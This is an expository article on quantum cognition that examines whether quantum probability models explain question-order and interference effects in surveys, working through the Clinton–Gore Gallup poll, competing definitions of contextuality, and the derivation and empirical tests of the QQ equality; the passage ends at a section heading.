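# Contextuality and interference in human choice: does quantum probability explain order and context effects?

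## Order effects, interference effects and the meanings of contextuality

Quantum cognition is a research programme that models human judgment and choice with the probability rules physicists use for quantum measurements. Much of its evidence comes from order effects, in which people's answers to a question depend on which question came before it. Survey researchers have studied these effects since the 1940s and usually attribute them to ordinary causes such as comparison, memory and a wish to seem fair. Advocates of the quantum models think the models account for these data well and that classical probability does not. Critics reply that classical probability also works well once a model lets people's state of mind change as they answer. The dispute is about the mathematics, and the quantum models do not assume that the brain is a quantum device.

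### The Clinton and Gore poll

On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 people in the United States two questions. Half were asked "Do you generally think Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy?" and then the same question about Al Gore, Clinton's vice-president. The other half were asked about Gore first. Moore's (2002) review, *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, made the poll well known, and quantum modellers have used it repeatedly since. Clinton was judged honest and trustworthy by 50% of the people asked about him first and 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each was judged first and 3 points when each was judged second.

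Those percentages treat each politician separately. For the argument over quantum models one needs the joint answers, that is, how many people gave each pair of answers in each order. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, supply them:

| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
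| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |
| *All who said yes to Clinton* | 0.5347 | 0.5880 |
| *All who said yes to Gore* | 0.6667 | 0.7616 |

The totals in the last two rows differ from Moore's percentages because Wang and Busemeyer left out everyone who did not answer yes or no. This removed 62 people from each group, so the order of the questions did not change how many were left out.

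Here, an order effect is a change in the joint frequencies when the questions are asked in the other order. The first row gives the usual example, in which 49% said yes to both when Clinton came first and 56% when Gore did. The frequencies correspond to whole counts (219 of 447 people, 243 of 432, and so on), and a chi-square test on those counts gives about 10.1 with three degrees of freedom, a result that chance alone would produce roughly one time in fifty. The effect is probably real, but this is not overwhelming evidence by itself. The evidence is firm for Gore's fall of 9.5 points, but Clinton's rise of 5.3 points, tested alone on these reduced samples, would not be significant at the conventional 5% level.

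Other order effects are much larger. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (Stark et al., 2020) takes as one of its starting points a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let Communist reporters into the country to send news home. Among people who had first said whether a Communist country should admit American reporters, 73% were willing.

### Moore's four kinds

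Moore distinguished four patterns, each with its own Gallup poll: consistency, contrast, additive and subtractive effects. *Order Effects in Sequential Measurements of Non-Commuting Psychological Observables* (Atmanspacher and Römer, 2012) traces the first two to earlier work by Schuman and Presser (1981) and credits Moore with the other two. The percentages below are Moore's, as reprinted in *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (Moreira and Wichert, 2017). That paper's tables attach the second-question figures to the wrong person, so the figures are corrected here using Wang and Busemeyer's joint frequencies.

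| Kind | Subject of the two questions | Share when first → when second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Are Clinton and Gore honest? (1997) | Clinton 50 → 57, Gore 68 → 60 | 18 → 3 |
| Contrast | Are Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole honest? (1995) | Gingrich 41 → 33, Dole 60 → 64 | 19 → 31 |
| Additive | Do many or almost all whites dislike blacks, and blacks whites? (1996) | Whites 41 → 53, blacks 46 → 56 | 5 → 3 |
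| Subtractive | Should Pete Rose and Joe Jackson be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? (1999) | Rose 64 → 52, Jackson 45 → 33 | 19 → 19 |

When each question is asked second rather than first, the two shares move closer together in a consistency effect and further apart in a contrast effect. Both shares rise in an additive effect and fall in a subtractive effect. These definitions overlap a little, because the gap also narrows in the additive poll. Atmanspacher and Römer therefore use "consistency" and "contrast" mainly for cases where one share rises and the other falls.

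The ordinary explanations differ from poll to poll. According to Wang and Busemeyer, Moore explains the consistency effect by saying that people see Clinton and Gore as very much alike, so a judgment of one carries over to the other. The reporters experiment also produced a consistency effect, but its likely cause is a norm of even-handedness. People who have demanded access for American journalists find it awkward to refuse the same to the other side. Stark and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind, and for a second one that they attribute to subtraction or perceptual contrast, in 25,640 people from the United States and eleven other countries. They found both effects.

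Perceptual contrast is the natural explanation for the Gingrich and Dole poll. Respondents judge the second man against the first, so Dole looks better after Gingrich than alone, and Gingrich looks worse after Dole. Priming is the obvious candidate for the additive poll. A question about one group's hostility brings instances of racial hostility to mind, and these are still easy to recall when respondents answer the next question.

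The subtractive poll is a messier case. Gallup's interviewers read out a sentence of background before each question: Rose was ineligible because of charges of gambling on baseball, Jackson because of charges of taking gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series. By the time of the second question a respondent had heard about two scandals, and the lower support may owe as much to the extra information as to the first answer. (Survey researchers also speak of "subtraction" in another sense. People who have just approved of abortion in specific circumstances are less willing, as CBS News notes, to say that they approve of it in general, presumably because they take the general question to cover whatever is left over. That is a shift in how people understand one question, and it need not lower both.)

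All of this is sensible psychology, but between them similarity, contrast and priming can explain a shift in nearly any direction, and none of them predicts its size. The quantum modellers saw this weakness. Wang and Busemeyer noticed, for instance, that in the Clinton and Gore table the total of matching answers barely depends on the order (0.7785 against 0.7755). Their model predicts this regularity, known as the QQ equality, while similarity and contrast give no reason to expect it.

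### Why a single joint distribution cannot produce the table

Suppose that every respondent arrives with settled opinions of both politicians and reports them. There are then four types of people, one for each row of the table's upper part, and each type makes up a fixed share of the public. These shares can be anything, so the two opinions may be correlated to any degree. Together the shares form a single joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of answers and determines every observed frequency regardless of question order.

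Let $w$ be the share of people who think both men honest. If Gallup divided its sample at random, the share in each half is $w$, apart from sampling error. The estimate of $w$ is 0.4899 from the Clinton-first half and 0.5625 from the Gore-first half, so no single value of $w$ matches both.

Conditional probabilities offer no way out. Of those who said yes to Clinton when he came first, 91.6% went on to say yes to Gore. Of those who said yes to Gore first, 73.9% went on to say yes to Clinton. There is nothing odd in the two percentages being different, but if they come from one distribution the product rule ties them together:

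$$P(C)\,P(G\mid C) = P(C \text{ and } G) = P(G)\,P(C\mid G).$$

The left side comes to 0.5347 × 0.916 ≈ 0.490 and the right side to 0.7616 × 0.739 ≈ 0.563. Under classical probability the two would be equal, because it represents "yes to Clinton" and "yes to Gore" as sets, and the overlap of two sets is the same whichever is named first.

One could add the question order to the description and use one distribution for Clinton-first interviews and another for Gore-first interviews. This is valid probability theory. Wang and Busemeyer object that it only redescribes the results after the fact and places no constraint on them, which is fair if nothing more is said about how the two distributions are related. A theory of how the first answer shapes the second would specify that relation.

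### Total probability and interference

A second way to read the table starts from the law of total probability. For any two events $A$ and $B$, with $\bar{A}$ for "not $A$",

$$P(B) = P(B\mid A)\,P(A) + P(B\mid \bar{A})\,P(\bar{A}).$$

Blutner and beim Graben, in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), derive the law of total probability from three assumptions: the event $B$ divides exactly into "$B$ and $A$" and "$B$ and not $A$"; the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up; and a conditional probability is the probability of the joint event divided by the probability of the condition. The first assumption fails in quantum probability for some pairs of events.

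Let $A$ be "yes to Clinton" and $B$ be "yes to Gore", with the right-hand side calculated from the Clinton-first group. People who said yes to Clinton (0.5347 of the group) said yes to Gore with frequency 0.916, and the rest (0.4653) with frequency 0.380. The sum is about 0.667. When the Gore question came first, 0.7616 said yes. The difference, about −0.095, is an interference effect. This means that the overall frequency of an answer to one question changes when another question comes before it, even after summing over all the answers to the other question. For Clinton the corresponding figure is +0.053.

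Papers in this field often describe such a difference as a violation of the law of total probability, which is true in a sense but can mislead. The law holds exactly within the Clinton-first group, because the 0.667 is the sum of two rows of the table, and it holds trivially within the Gore-first group. It fails only when one takes the conditional frequencies from one group and the overall frequency from the other, which assumes that being asked about Clinton did not change people's opinion of Gore. A departure from the formula could therefore mean that human judgment violates classical probability, or just that this assumption is false.

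The term "interference" can also mislead. In physics, interference occurs when waves, or the quantum states that behave like them, reinforce or cancel one another. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, warn against reading this physical meaning into the psychological term, because entirely classical models can also produce interference effects.

They also prove that an interference effect always brings an order effect with it. If both orders gave the same joint table, summing over the Clinton answers would give the same share for Gore in both, and in the Gore-first order that share is the share for Gore alone. But an order effect can occur without an interference effect. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, describe an imaginary case in which order changes the joint frequencies but not the frequency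 of yes to each question. Exactly half the respondents say yes to each question in either order, but the two answers always agree in one order and always disagree in the other.

### Reporting a state and changing it

The argument against a single joint distribution relied on the assumption that people report opinions they already have. Wang and colleagues (2013) describe this as the traditional assumption of cognitive models, in which the recorded answer reflects the person's state just before the question. Many psychologists doubt it for reasons unrelated to quantum theory. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2015) adopts the constructionist view of attitudes, on which people form an opinion of Al Gore's honesty when asked, rather than retrieving a ready-made one from memory. They form it from whatever is on their minds, including the answer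 they have just given about Clinton.

The concept of an instrument, which comes from the theory of quantum measurement, covers both possibilities. An instrument is a rule that gives, for any state, the probability of each answer and the state that the answer leaves behind. In the classical version the possible states of mind form a finite set, and the instrument for question $A$ is a table of probabilities $I_A(x, s' \mid s)$: the chance that a person in state $s$ gives answer $x$ and ends up in state $s'$. If $\rho(s)$ is the share of people who start in state $s$, the joint frequencies for $A$ followed by $B$ are

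$$P(A{=}x,\ B{=}y) = \sum_{s,\,s',\,s''} \rho(s)\, I_A(x, s'\mid s)\, I_B(y, s''\mid s').$$

The second instrument acts on $s'$, the state the first answer left behind, and this is where order can enter.

A Bayesian model, in the terminology of Tull and Ozawa, is the special case in which the state never changes, so that $s'$ always equals $s$. Answers may still be partly random; each state has a probability $M_A(x\mid s)$ of producing answer $x$. The sum then reduces to

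$$P(A{=}x,\ B{=}y) = \sum_{s} \rho(s)\, M_A(x\mid s)\, M_B(y\mid s),$$

and swapping the two questions only swaps two factors in a product. So a Bayesian model always amounts to one joint distribution for both orders, and randomness in the answering does nothing to rescue it from the Clinton and Gore table.

A classical model can easily produce order effects if answering a question changes the respondent's state. Suppose a mind has a single switch, set to "yes". Question $A$ reads the switch and leaves it alone. Question $B$ reads the switch and then flips it. Asked $A$ and then $B$, this mind answers yes and yes; asked $B$ and then $A$, it answers yes and no. The switch is not a serious theory of survey response, but it has an order effect and an interference effect, and all its probabilities are classical. Tull and Ozawa use similar toy models to make the point that there is nothing inherently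 non-classical about a question that disturbs the state of the person answering.

A quantum instrument replaces the distribution over states with a matrix. Each possible answer has its own linear operation on that matrix, which determines both the probability of the answer and the state afterwards. Wang and Busemeyer apply a simple special case, the projective quantum model, to question order. It represents beliefs as a vector and answers as subspaces, and giving an answer projects the vector onto that answer's subspace. Projections do not generally commute, so applying them in a different order can give a different result.

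Tull and Ozawa observe that most of the literature compares projective quantum models with Bayesian ones. These models differ both in their mathematics, quantum or classical, and in whether answering a question can change a person's mind. An order effect by itself shows only that the second difference matters. To credit the quantum formalism with explaining the effect, one would have to compare it with classical models that also allow this change.

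Using a quantum instrument also implies nothing about what happens in neurons. De Barros (2012), in *Joint probabilities and quantum cognition*, distinguishes two positions that outsiders often confuse. He defends the view that the brain is a classical system that the mathematics of quantum theory describes well, and separates it from the view, which he associates with the physicist Roger Penrose, that brain processes are quantum processes. He also offers a possible mechanism: groups of neurons that fire in rhythm behave somewhat like waves, and classical waves can reinforce and cancel one another. Tull and Ozawa likewise treat the quantum description as a high-level account that may rest on an ordinary neural network. What follows therefore doesn't depend on evidence for or against quantum physics in the brain.

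### Three uses of "contextuality"

Both camps say they are investigating whether human judgment is "contextual", but they give different answers partly because they mean different things by the word.

In its loosest sense, contextuality means that answers vary with circumstances. De Barros uses this sense when he calls contextuality common in the social sciences. His example is a survey on lethal force by the police, where answers would depend on whether the opening questions were about abusive officers or dangerous criminals. Nobody disputes that this kind of contextuality exists. According to Dzhafarov and colleagues, it is also all that Wang and Busemeyer mean when they call the question order effect a "contextual effect".

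The second use of "contextuality" is more exact. De Barros calls a set of variables contextual if and only if no single joint distribution is consistent with all the observed frequencies. Busemeyer and Wang (2018) define "context effects" in nearly the same words in *Hilbert Space Multidimensional Theory*. The case for quantum models relies on this definition, because data that are contextual in this sense rule out every Bayesian model. The Clinton and Gore poll data are contextual in this sense, as we saw from the two values of $w$.

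The definition is weak, which is a drawback for anyone looking for something distinctively quantum. Suppose the only effect is that hearing about Clinton makes some people think less of Gore. This is a direct influence, meaning that an earlier question changes how often people give each answer to a later one. No single joint distribution will then fit both orders, although this influence is no more mysterious than the switch.

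Dzhafarov and colleagues therefore defend a strict use of "contextuality", reserving it for dependence on context that remains after all direct influences are accounted for. They treat the answers about Gore in first and second place as two different variables, because no respondent gives both. Since 76.2% said yes when Gore came first and 66.7% when he came second, the two variables must disagree for at least 9.5% of any imagined population that gave both answers. For Clinton the minimum is 5.3%. These minima measure the direct influences. The system is contextual in the strict sense if no single imagined population could reach both minima at once and still reproduce the two joint tables. Otherwise, direct influences account for all the dependence on context. One can test this by applying a formal criterion to the observed frequencies.

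The imaginary case of the two evenly split questions is contextual by this test. Each question gets 50% in both orders, so both minima are zero. But the two answers agree in one order and disagree in the other, so everyone would have to change at least one answer between orders.

In physics the second and third uses often agree, because in many experiments the frequencies for one measurement do not depend on which other measurement accompanies it. Physicists call this condition no-signalling, and where it holds there are no direct influences to subtract. It almost never holds in surveys, so the two definitions differ there. The quantum modellers have kept to the second, while Dzhafarov and colleagues insist on the third. The 879 people in the Clinton and Gore table gave contextual answers on Busemeyer and Wang's definition, but Dzhafarov and colleagues, who included the same poll among the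 73 they examined, found no evidence of contextuality on theirs.

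## The quantum account of question order and its prediction

The Clinton and Gore table needs an explanation under any definition of contextuality. Wang and Busemeyer offer one, the projective quantum model. Its four postulates come from quantum theory, except that the events are answers to attitude questions instead of readings on a laboratory instrument.

### Beliefs as a vector, answers as subspaces

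The first postulate represents a person's beliefs about a subject as a vector of length one in a space that may have many dimensions. Each axis stands for a pattern of features that the person might see in the subject, so 100 yes-or-no features would give $2^{100}$ axes. This is the least unusual part of the theory, since psychologists' models of memory had used vectors of features for decades.

By the second postulate, each possible answer is a subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional space through the origin. The subspaces for "yes" and "no" to the same question are at right angles and together span the whole space.

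The third postulate states that the probability of an answer is the squared length of the belief vector's orthogonal projection onto the subspace for that answer. The probabilities of yes and no add up to one by Pythagoras's theorem. Wang and Busemeyer compare the projection to multiple regression. In their analogy, the person fits their beliefs to the features of the answer, and the squared length resembles $R^2$, the proportion of variance that the fit explains.

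Order effects come from the fourth postulate. After a person answers, the projection, rescaled to length one, replaces the old belief vector. So when someone who has said yes to Clinton is then asked about Gore, their belief vector already lies in the yes-to-Clinton subspace.

Let $P$ be the operation of projecting onto "yes to A" and $Q$ the same for "yes to B", and let $\psi$ be the belief vector. Yes to A has probability $\lVert P\psi\rVert^2$. Yes to B after that has probability $\lVert QP\psi\rVert^2/\lVert P\psi\rVert^2$, where the denominator comes from the stretching. Multiplying the two gives

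$$p(A_y B_y) = \lVert QP\psi\rVert^2 .$$

In the other order the probability is $\lVert PQ\psi\rVert^2$. If $PQ = QP$, the two probabilities are equal and the model predicts no order effect. Quantum theorists call such questions compatible. Questions whose projections do not commute are incompatible, and only these can show an order effect.

Wang and Busemeyer also expect two questions to be incompatible when the pair is new or unusual to the respondent, who then has to construct each answer on the spot, from a separate point of view, and change axes in between. People who have often thought about the two questions together can answer both from one set of axes, so order effects should fade with experience of the pair. That prediction is sensible, but testing it would require a measure of each respondent's experience, which a poll's joint frequencies don't provide.

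### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, Wang and Busemeyer give a respondent the belief vector (0.8367, 0.5477), with "yes to Clinton" as the horizontal axis and "no to Clinton" as the vertical axis. Squaring the coordinates gives probabilities of 0.70 for yes and 0.30 for no.

The Gore axes are the same pair turned through 45 degrees. Measured along them, the same vector has coordinates

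$$\frac{0.8367+0.5477}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.979, \qquad \frac{0.5477-0.8367}{\sqrt2}\approx -0.204,$$

so a respondent who hears the Gore question first says yes with probability 0.958 and no with probability 0.042.

After the first answer the belief vector lies along one of the four axes, and each Clinton axis makes an angle of 45 degrees with each Gore axis. The squared cosine of 45 degrees is one half. Whatever the first answer was, then, the respondent is equally likely to say yes or no to the second question. That gives all eight joint probabilities:

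| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.350 | 0.958 × 0.5 = 0.479 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.350 | 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.021 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.150 | 0.958 × 0.5 = 0.479 |
| No to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.150 | 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.021 |

With the same initial beliefs, the probability of answering yes to Gore and then no to Clinton is 0.48, while the probability of answering no to Clinton and then yes to Gore is 0.15.

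Clinton's total falls from 0.70 when he comes first to 0.50 when he comes second, and Gore's from 0.96 to 0.50, so a gap of 26 points disappears. Wang and Busemeyer present this as a consistency effect, which fits the shrinking gap. But both men lose support, so the example is subtractive by their own classification. In the real poll, Clinton gained. A two-dimensional model can move both men in the right direction, with Clinton rising and Gore falling, if the two "yes" axes are about 14 degrees apart and the belief vector matches the poll's first-question totals. But each then moves by some 20 points, compared with 5 and 9 in the data.

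The trouble is that in two dimensions the chance of yes to Gore after yes to Clinton must equal the chance of yes to Clinton after yes to Gore, because both are the squared cosine of the same angle. In the poll these frequencies are 92% and 74%. Wang and Busemeyer mean the example only as an illustration. In their general model an answer can be a plane or a larger subspace, the belief vector can land on different lines within it, and the two frequencies can differ. (Small models face other strict constraints too; Brody (2024), in *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter*, derives one that an Ipsos poll of 2,158 people violates.)

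### The QQ equality

Extra dimensions make the model so flexible that one may wonder whether any data could contradict it. Some could. For every belief vector, every pair of projections and any number of dimensions, the total probability of matching answers is the same in both orders:

$$p(A_yB_y)+p(A_nB_n)=p(B_yA_y)+p(B_nA_n).$$

The proof takes a few lines. Projecting twice onto the same subspace has the same effect as projecting once, so $P^2=P$ and $Q^2=Q$. It follows that $\lVert QP\psi\rVert^2$ equals $\langle\psi|PQP|\psi\rangle$, the inner product of $\psi$ with $PQP\psi$. Projecting onto "no" is $I-P$ for A and $I-Q$ for B, where $I$ leaves every vector alone. With A first, the probability of matching answers is therefore $\langle\psi|M|\psi\rangle$, where

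$$M = PQP + (I-P)(I-Q)(I-P).$$

Multiplying out the second term gives $I-P-Q+PQ+QP-PQP$. The last piece cancels the first term of $M$, which leaves

$$M = I-P-Q+PQ+QP.$$

Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ changes nothing in this expression, so $M$ is the same when B comes first. That is the QQ equality.

In the worked example, the matching answers total 0.350 + 0.150 = 0.50 with Clinton first and 0.479 + 0.021 = 0.50 with Gore first. The equality implies that if changing the order raises the share of "yes, yes" answers, it must lower the share of "no, no" answers by the same amount. In the Gallup poll, asking about Gore first instead of Clinton raised "yes, yes" by 7.3 percentage points and lowered "no, no" by 7.6.

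The proof works for every belief vector and every pair of projections, so the equality holds for each respondent separately. It therefore also holds for the average over a sample, even if respondents differ. A split poll can test the equality by randomly assigning respondents to the two question orders, although nobody answers in both.

Wang and Busemeyer originally reached the equality by a longer route. Yearsley, in *The Quantum Question Equality*, complains that their derivation hides which feature of quantum theory is responsible, and so makes it hard to know what the result teaches about cognition. The longer route does have one useful by-product. It expresses each man's gain or loss from coming second in terms of a similarity index $\theta$, which lies between −1 and 1. For Clinton,

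$$\text{change} = 2\,p(G_yC_y) - 2\theta\sqrt{p(C_y)\,p(G_y)},$$

where $p(C_y)$ and $p(G_y)$ are the frequencies of yes to a first question. For Gore, $p(C_yG_y)$ takes the place of $p(G_yC_y)$ and $\theta$ stays the same. One can therefore estimate $\theta$ twice from one poll. The Clinton and Gore data give 0.840 and 0.842, and Wang and Busemeyer take the high value as a measure of how alike people thought the two men, in line with Moore's explanation.

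The index also determines the direction of the effect. Both shares rise if $\theta$ is low enough, both fall if it is high enough, and in between one rises while the other falls. The model can therefore fit all four of Moore's patterns. However, one estimates $\theta$ from the order effects themselves, so the model does not predict which pattern a new pair of questions will produce. Similarity and contrast had the same weakness, but the quantum model adds the equality, a fixed relation between the sizes of the changes.

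### Six data sets and one failure

Wang and Busemeyer test the equality by subtracting the total of non-matching answers in one order from the total in the other. They call the difference $q$, and the model predicts that $q=0$. Their main test is the standard one for a difference between two independent proportions, which requires no fitting. They compute $q$ from the raw frequencies, divide it by its standard error, and reject the model if the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96. A second test fits all the probabilities under the constraint $q=0$ and compares the fit with an unconstrained one.

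They applied both tests to Moore's four polls and to two laboratory experiments of their own. One experiment repeated the questions about racial hostility, and the other asked about affirmative action for racial minorities and for women. The last column below, derived from their formula for the standard error, shows how large a difference would have counted against the model.

| Questions | People | Matching answers, one order → the other | Difference (points) | Significant if beyond |
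|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore | 879 | 0.7785 → 0.7755 | −0.3 | 5.5 |
| Gingrich and Dole | 814 | 0.5973 → 0.5941 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Hostility of whites and blacks, Gallup | 945 | 0.8214 → 0.8024 | −1.9 | 5.0 |
| Rose and Jackson | 968 | 0.6581 → 0.8095 | +15.1 | 5.6 |
| Hostility of whites and blacks, laboratory | 224 | 0.6466 → 0.7222 | +7.6 | 12.2 |
| Affirmative action, laboratory | 224 | 0.7967 → 0.8396 | +4.3 | 10.1 |

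Five of the six data sets are consistent with the prediction. The first two agree with it to within a third of a point. The standard error is near three points, so even a correct model would usually miss by more. The laboratory experiments provide little evidence, because a sample of 224 people would have revealed only a very large violation.

The Gallup poll on racial hostility is the most impressive of the tests the equality passes. When the question about blacks came first, the share who thought many whites but not many blacks were hostile rose by 12 points, and the share with the opposite pair of answers fell by 10. These large changes nearly cancel. However, the proof does not strictly cover this poll, because Gallup offered three answers (only a few, many, almost all) and the analysis merges the last two into a "yes". Under the model's rules, answering "many" projects a respondent's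 state onto the subspace for "many", not onto the larger one for "many or almost all", so the equality need not hold after the merging. Yearsley thinks it very unlikely that the equality can be extended to questions with more than two answers. An advocate could reply that people first decide whether hostility is common and only then how common, but that is an extra assumption.

The Rose and Jackson poll clearly violates the prediction ($z = 5.3$). When Jackson came first, "yes, yes" grew by 8 points and "no, no" by 7, but under the model, one must shrink as the other grows. Wang and Busemeyer say the model predicts this failure. Their derivation assumes that only answering the first question changes the respondent's state before the second, but here the interviewer also read out a sentence about the second player's scandal.

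*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects to this defence on the grounds that each background sentence could be treated as part of the question that follows it. The poll would then consist of two long questions asked in two orders, with nothing in between, and the equality should hold. One mathematical reply is that hearing new information may rotate the belief vector before the person projects it. A rotation followed by a projection is not itself a projection, so the proof no longer applies. But every question conveys some information, if only that a pollster thinks the matter worth raising, so the defence needs a rule, stated before anyone looks at the data, for how much information is too much. Wang and Busemeyer's reason for setting this poll aside is plausible, but they gave it in the same paper that reported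 the poll's failure to satisfy the equality.

### The test on 70 national surveys

A year later, Wang, Solloway, Shiffrin and colleagues (2014) reported a much larger test in *Context effects produced by question orders reveal quantum nature of human judgments*. They checked the equality in 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and in two laboratory experiments. Four of the surveys were Gallup polls, according to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014), and the Pew Research Center conducted the other 66 between 2001 and 2011.

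The Pew surveys are the more valuable part, because they include all the available surveys in which Pew varied the order of two questions over a decade, whereas the other four had attracted attention for showing order effects. *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, by Costello and Watts, reprints the page with the main results. Each Pew survey yields one chi-square statistic for the order effect and another for $q$. If all the departures from zero were due to chance, each set of 66 statistics would follow the theoretical chi-square distribution. The order-effect statistics departed from it ($p = 0.0004$), but those for $q$ showed no significant departure ($p = 0.46$). So order affected answers across the Pew surveys, and the data gave no sign that the equality was violated.

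The second result is nonsignificant, so its weight depends on how likely the test was to detect a violation of the equality. To estimate that chance roughly, suppose the test for order effects adds up 66 statistics with three degrees of freedom each. A $p$-value of 0.0004 then implies that the true order effects in a typical Pew survey were somewhat smaller than the sampling error. If effects of that size had gone in random directions, unconstrained by the equality, the corresponding sum for $q$ would have reached significance only about three times in five. The Pew result favours the equality, but a nonsignificant result would have been fairly likely even if the equality did not hold.

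The best evidence for the equality comes from the surveys with large order effects. Wang, Solloway and colleagues measured the size of an effect by adding the absolute changes in the two matching cells, doing the same for the two non-matching cells, and taking the larger sum. This comes to 0.15 for Clinton and Gore and 0.22 for the Gallup poll on racial hostility. The size of $q$ cannot exceed this measure, so when the order effect is near zero, $q$ must be too, and a small $q$ is no evidence for the equality. They therefore looked separately at the 17 studies with an effect above 0.10. In these studies $q$ could have been large but stayed small. Its ratio to the order effect was well below one and shrank towards zero as the effects grew.

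Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?*, summarise the test with a scatterplot instead. Each point plots the change in one cell of a survey against the change in its partner. If the equality holds, every point lies on a line of slope −1. The correlation was −0.82, or −0.73 without two extreme cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shares of one sample must add up to 100%, so when one cell is too high by chance, the others tend to be too low. For two cells with shares as large as "yes, yes" and "no, no" in the Clinton and Gore poll, sampling error alone would produce a correlation of about −0.6.

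Inside Science reported one exception to the equality, a survey that asked a third question between the two. The model does not predict the equality in that case, because the proof requires the second projection to follow directly on the first, and an intervening answer would project the belief vector somewhere else. Wang, Solloway and colleagues took the exception as further confirmation. It at least shows that the equality is not automatically true of every pair of survey questions.

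### Later tests

There have been few independent tests, all much smaller than the 2014 study. The most informative is *Does the coexistence of literal and figurative meanings in metaphor comprehension yield novel meaning?* (Fuyama, 2023). Fuyama recruited 1,000 Japanese speakers online and analysed the answers of 949. Participants read 21 sentences such as "Benny is a ghost" and were asked, in random order, whether a literal reading and a figurative reading of each agreed with their own. Fuyama proposed that a reader might hold both meanings in a superposition, a quantum state that is not simply one or the other, and that answers showing an order effect while satisfying the QQ equality would reveal it.

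Of the 16 sentences with usable statistics, Fuyama retained the equality in 14 but reported a significant order effect in only three, so most of the 14 passes are uninformative. Two sentences had order effects well beyond chance, with $p$-values near 0.002. One of these, "Benny is a ghost", violated the equality ($p = 0.034$), and the other, "Augustus is a slave", narrowly satisfied it ($p = 0.059$). Two rejections in 16 tests are not very surprising even if the equality is true, so the study doesn't refute it. But the study offers little support for the equality either, and a passed test is weak evidence that readers were in a superposition.

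Fuyama also argued that the 2014 study's statistical model was too weak because it held $q$ constant without requiring it to be zero, and replaced it with a stricter model. This criticism does not apply to the 2013 paper, which requires $q=0$.

Yearsley and Trueblood (2017) asked for probability estimates instead of yes-or-no answers. Participants judged how likely a candidate was to win the 2016 Democratic or Republican nomination, given the results of two primaries. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* reports that they rated a candidate's chances higher when they learned of the win after the loss than when they learned of it before. Costello and Watts report that a version of the QQ equality nevertheless held on average. The form they give compares estimates after two wins and after two losses. Giving more weight to the latest result would affect these estimates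 less than those in the mixed cases, so this may have been an easy test.

Švogor (2018), in *Kvantno probabilističko modeliranje u kognitivnoj psihologiji*, a master's thesis at the University of Rijeka, ran a more demanding test by asking participants three yes-or-no questions about a painting in different orders. All three questions showed order effects, and the data fitted the equality. Švogor then derived a further prediction, that $q$ should not depend on the third question. When the third question comes first, this follows because the question leaves behind some belief vector, and the equality holds for every belief vector. The model did not account well for these data, and Švogor proposed extending the theory to cover three or more questions. A master's thesis is weak evidence, but the design is good because it tests the claim that the equality holds whatever the state of mind.

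Others have proposed using the equality to test quantum models outside surveys. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) applies it to the tendency to judge "A and B" more probable than B alone, because advocates of these models explain that tendency with the same projections.

### How much the equality rules out

Advocates stress that the prediction involves no fitting. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) calls the result striking because the model has no free parameter that could be adjusted to accommodate a failure. That is true of the equality but would not be true of the model as a whole. Each question order gives four frequencies that add up to one, leaving three free numbers per order and six in total. The equality fixes one of the six. The bound on $\theta$ excludes some extreme combinations of the others, but in all six of Wang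 and Busemeyer's data sets the index lies between 0.55 and 0.86, well within the bound.

Suppose we have the full table for the half of the Clinton and Gore poll that was asked about Clinton first, and learn that 56.25% of the other half said yes to both men. The equality then predicts that 21.6% of that half said no to both, which is close to the true figure of 21.3%. But the equality could not have predicted that "yes, yes" would rise by seven points when Gore came first, rather than fall or stay the same, or how the non-matching answers would divide between the two men.

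By comparison, a single joint distribution for both orders fixes three of the six numbers, since it requires the two tables to be identical. It automatically satisfies the equality but cannot produce an order effect. The equality can therefore rule out only models that allow order effects. One that it rules out is the one-switch mind described earlier, which gives matching answers every time in one order and never in the other. Wang and Busemeyer point out that Markov models, in which a classical state changes from one question to the next, do not satisfy the equality in general either.

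The phrase "in general" allows for special cases. Wang, Solloway and colleagues tried two classical models, one in which people tend to repeat their first answer and one in which they use it as an anchor and adjust from it. They found that the constraints needed to satisfy the equality could prevent such models from producing the order effects. They invited others to develop better models, and *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds with a class of classical models based on repeated choices.

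The equality also tests a narrower claim than quantum theory as a whole. According to *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025), data that violate it cannot come from projective measurements. They could still come from a more general quantum instrument, which can change the state in other ways after an answer. A clear violation would therefore have refuted Wang and Busemeyer's model but not quantum cognition in general. Similarly, the 17 surveys with large order effects support a symmetry in how one answer disturbs the next, and projection is only one mechanism that would produce that symmetry.

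## Interference in decisions: the quantum account and its classical rivals

The projections that give the QQ equality also predict interference effects. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people choose between actions, with or without first settling another question.

### The interference term

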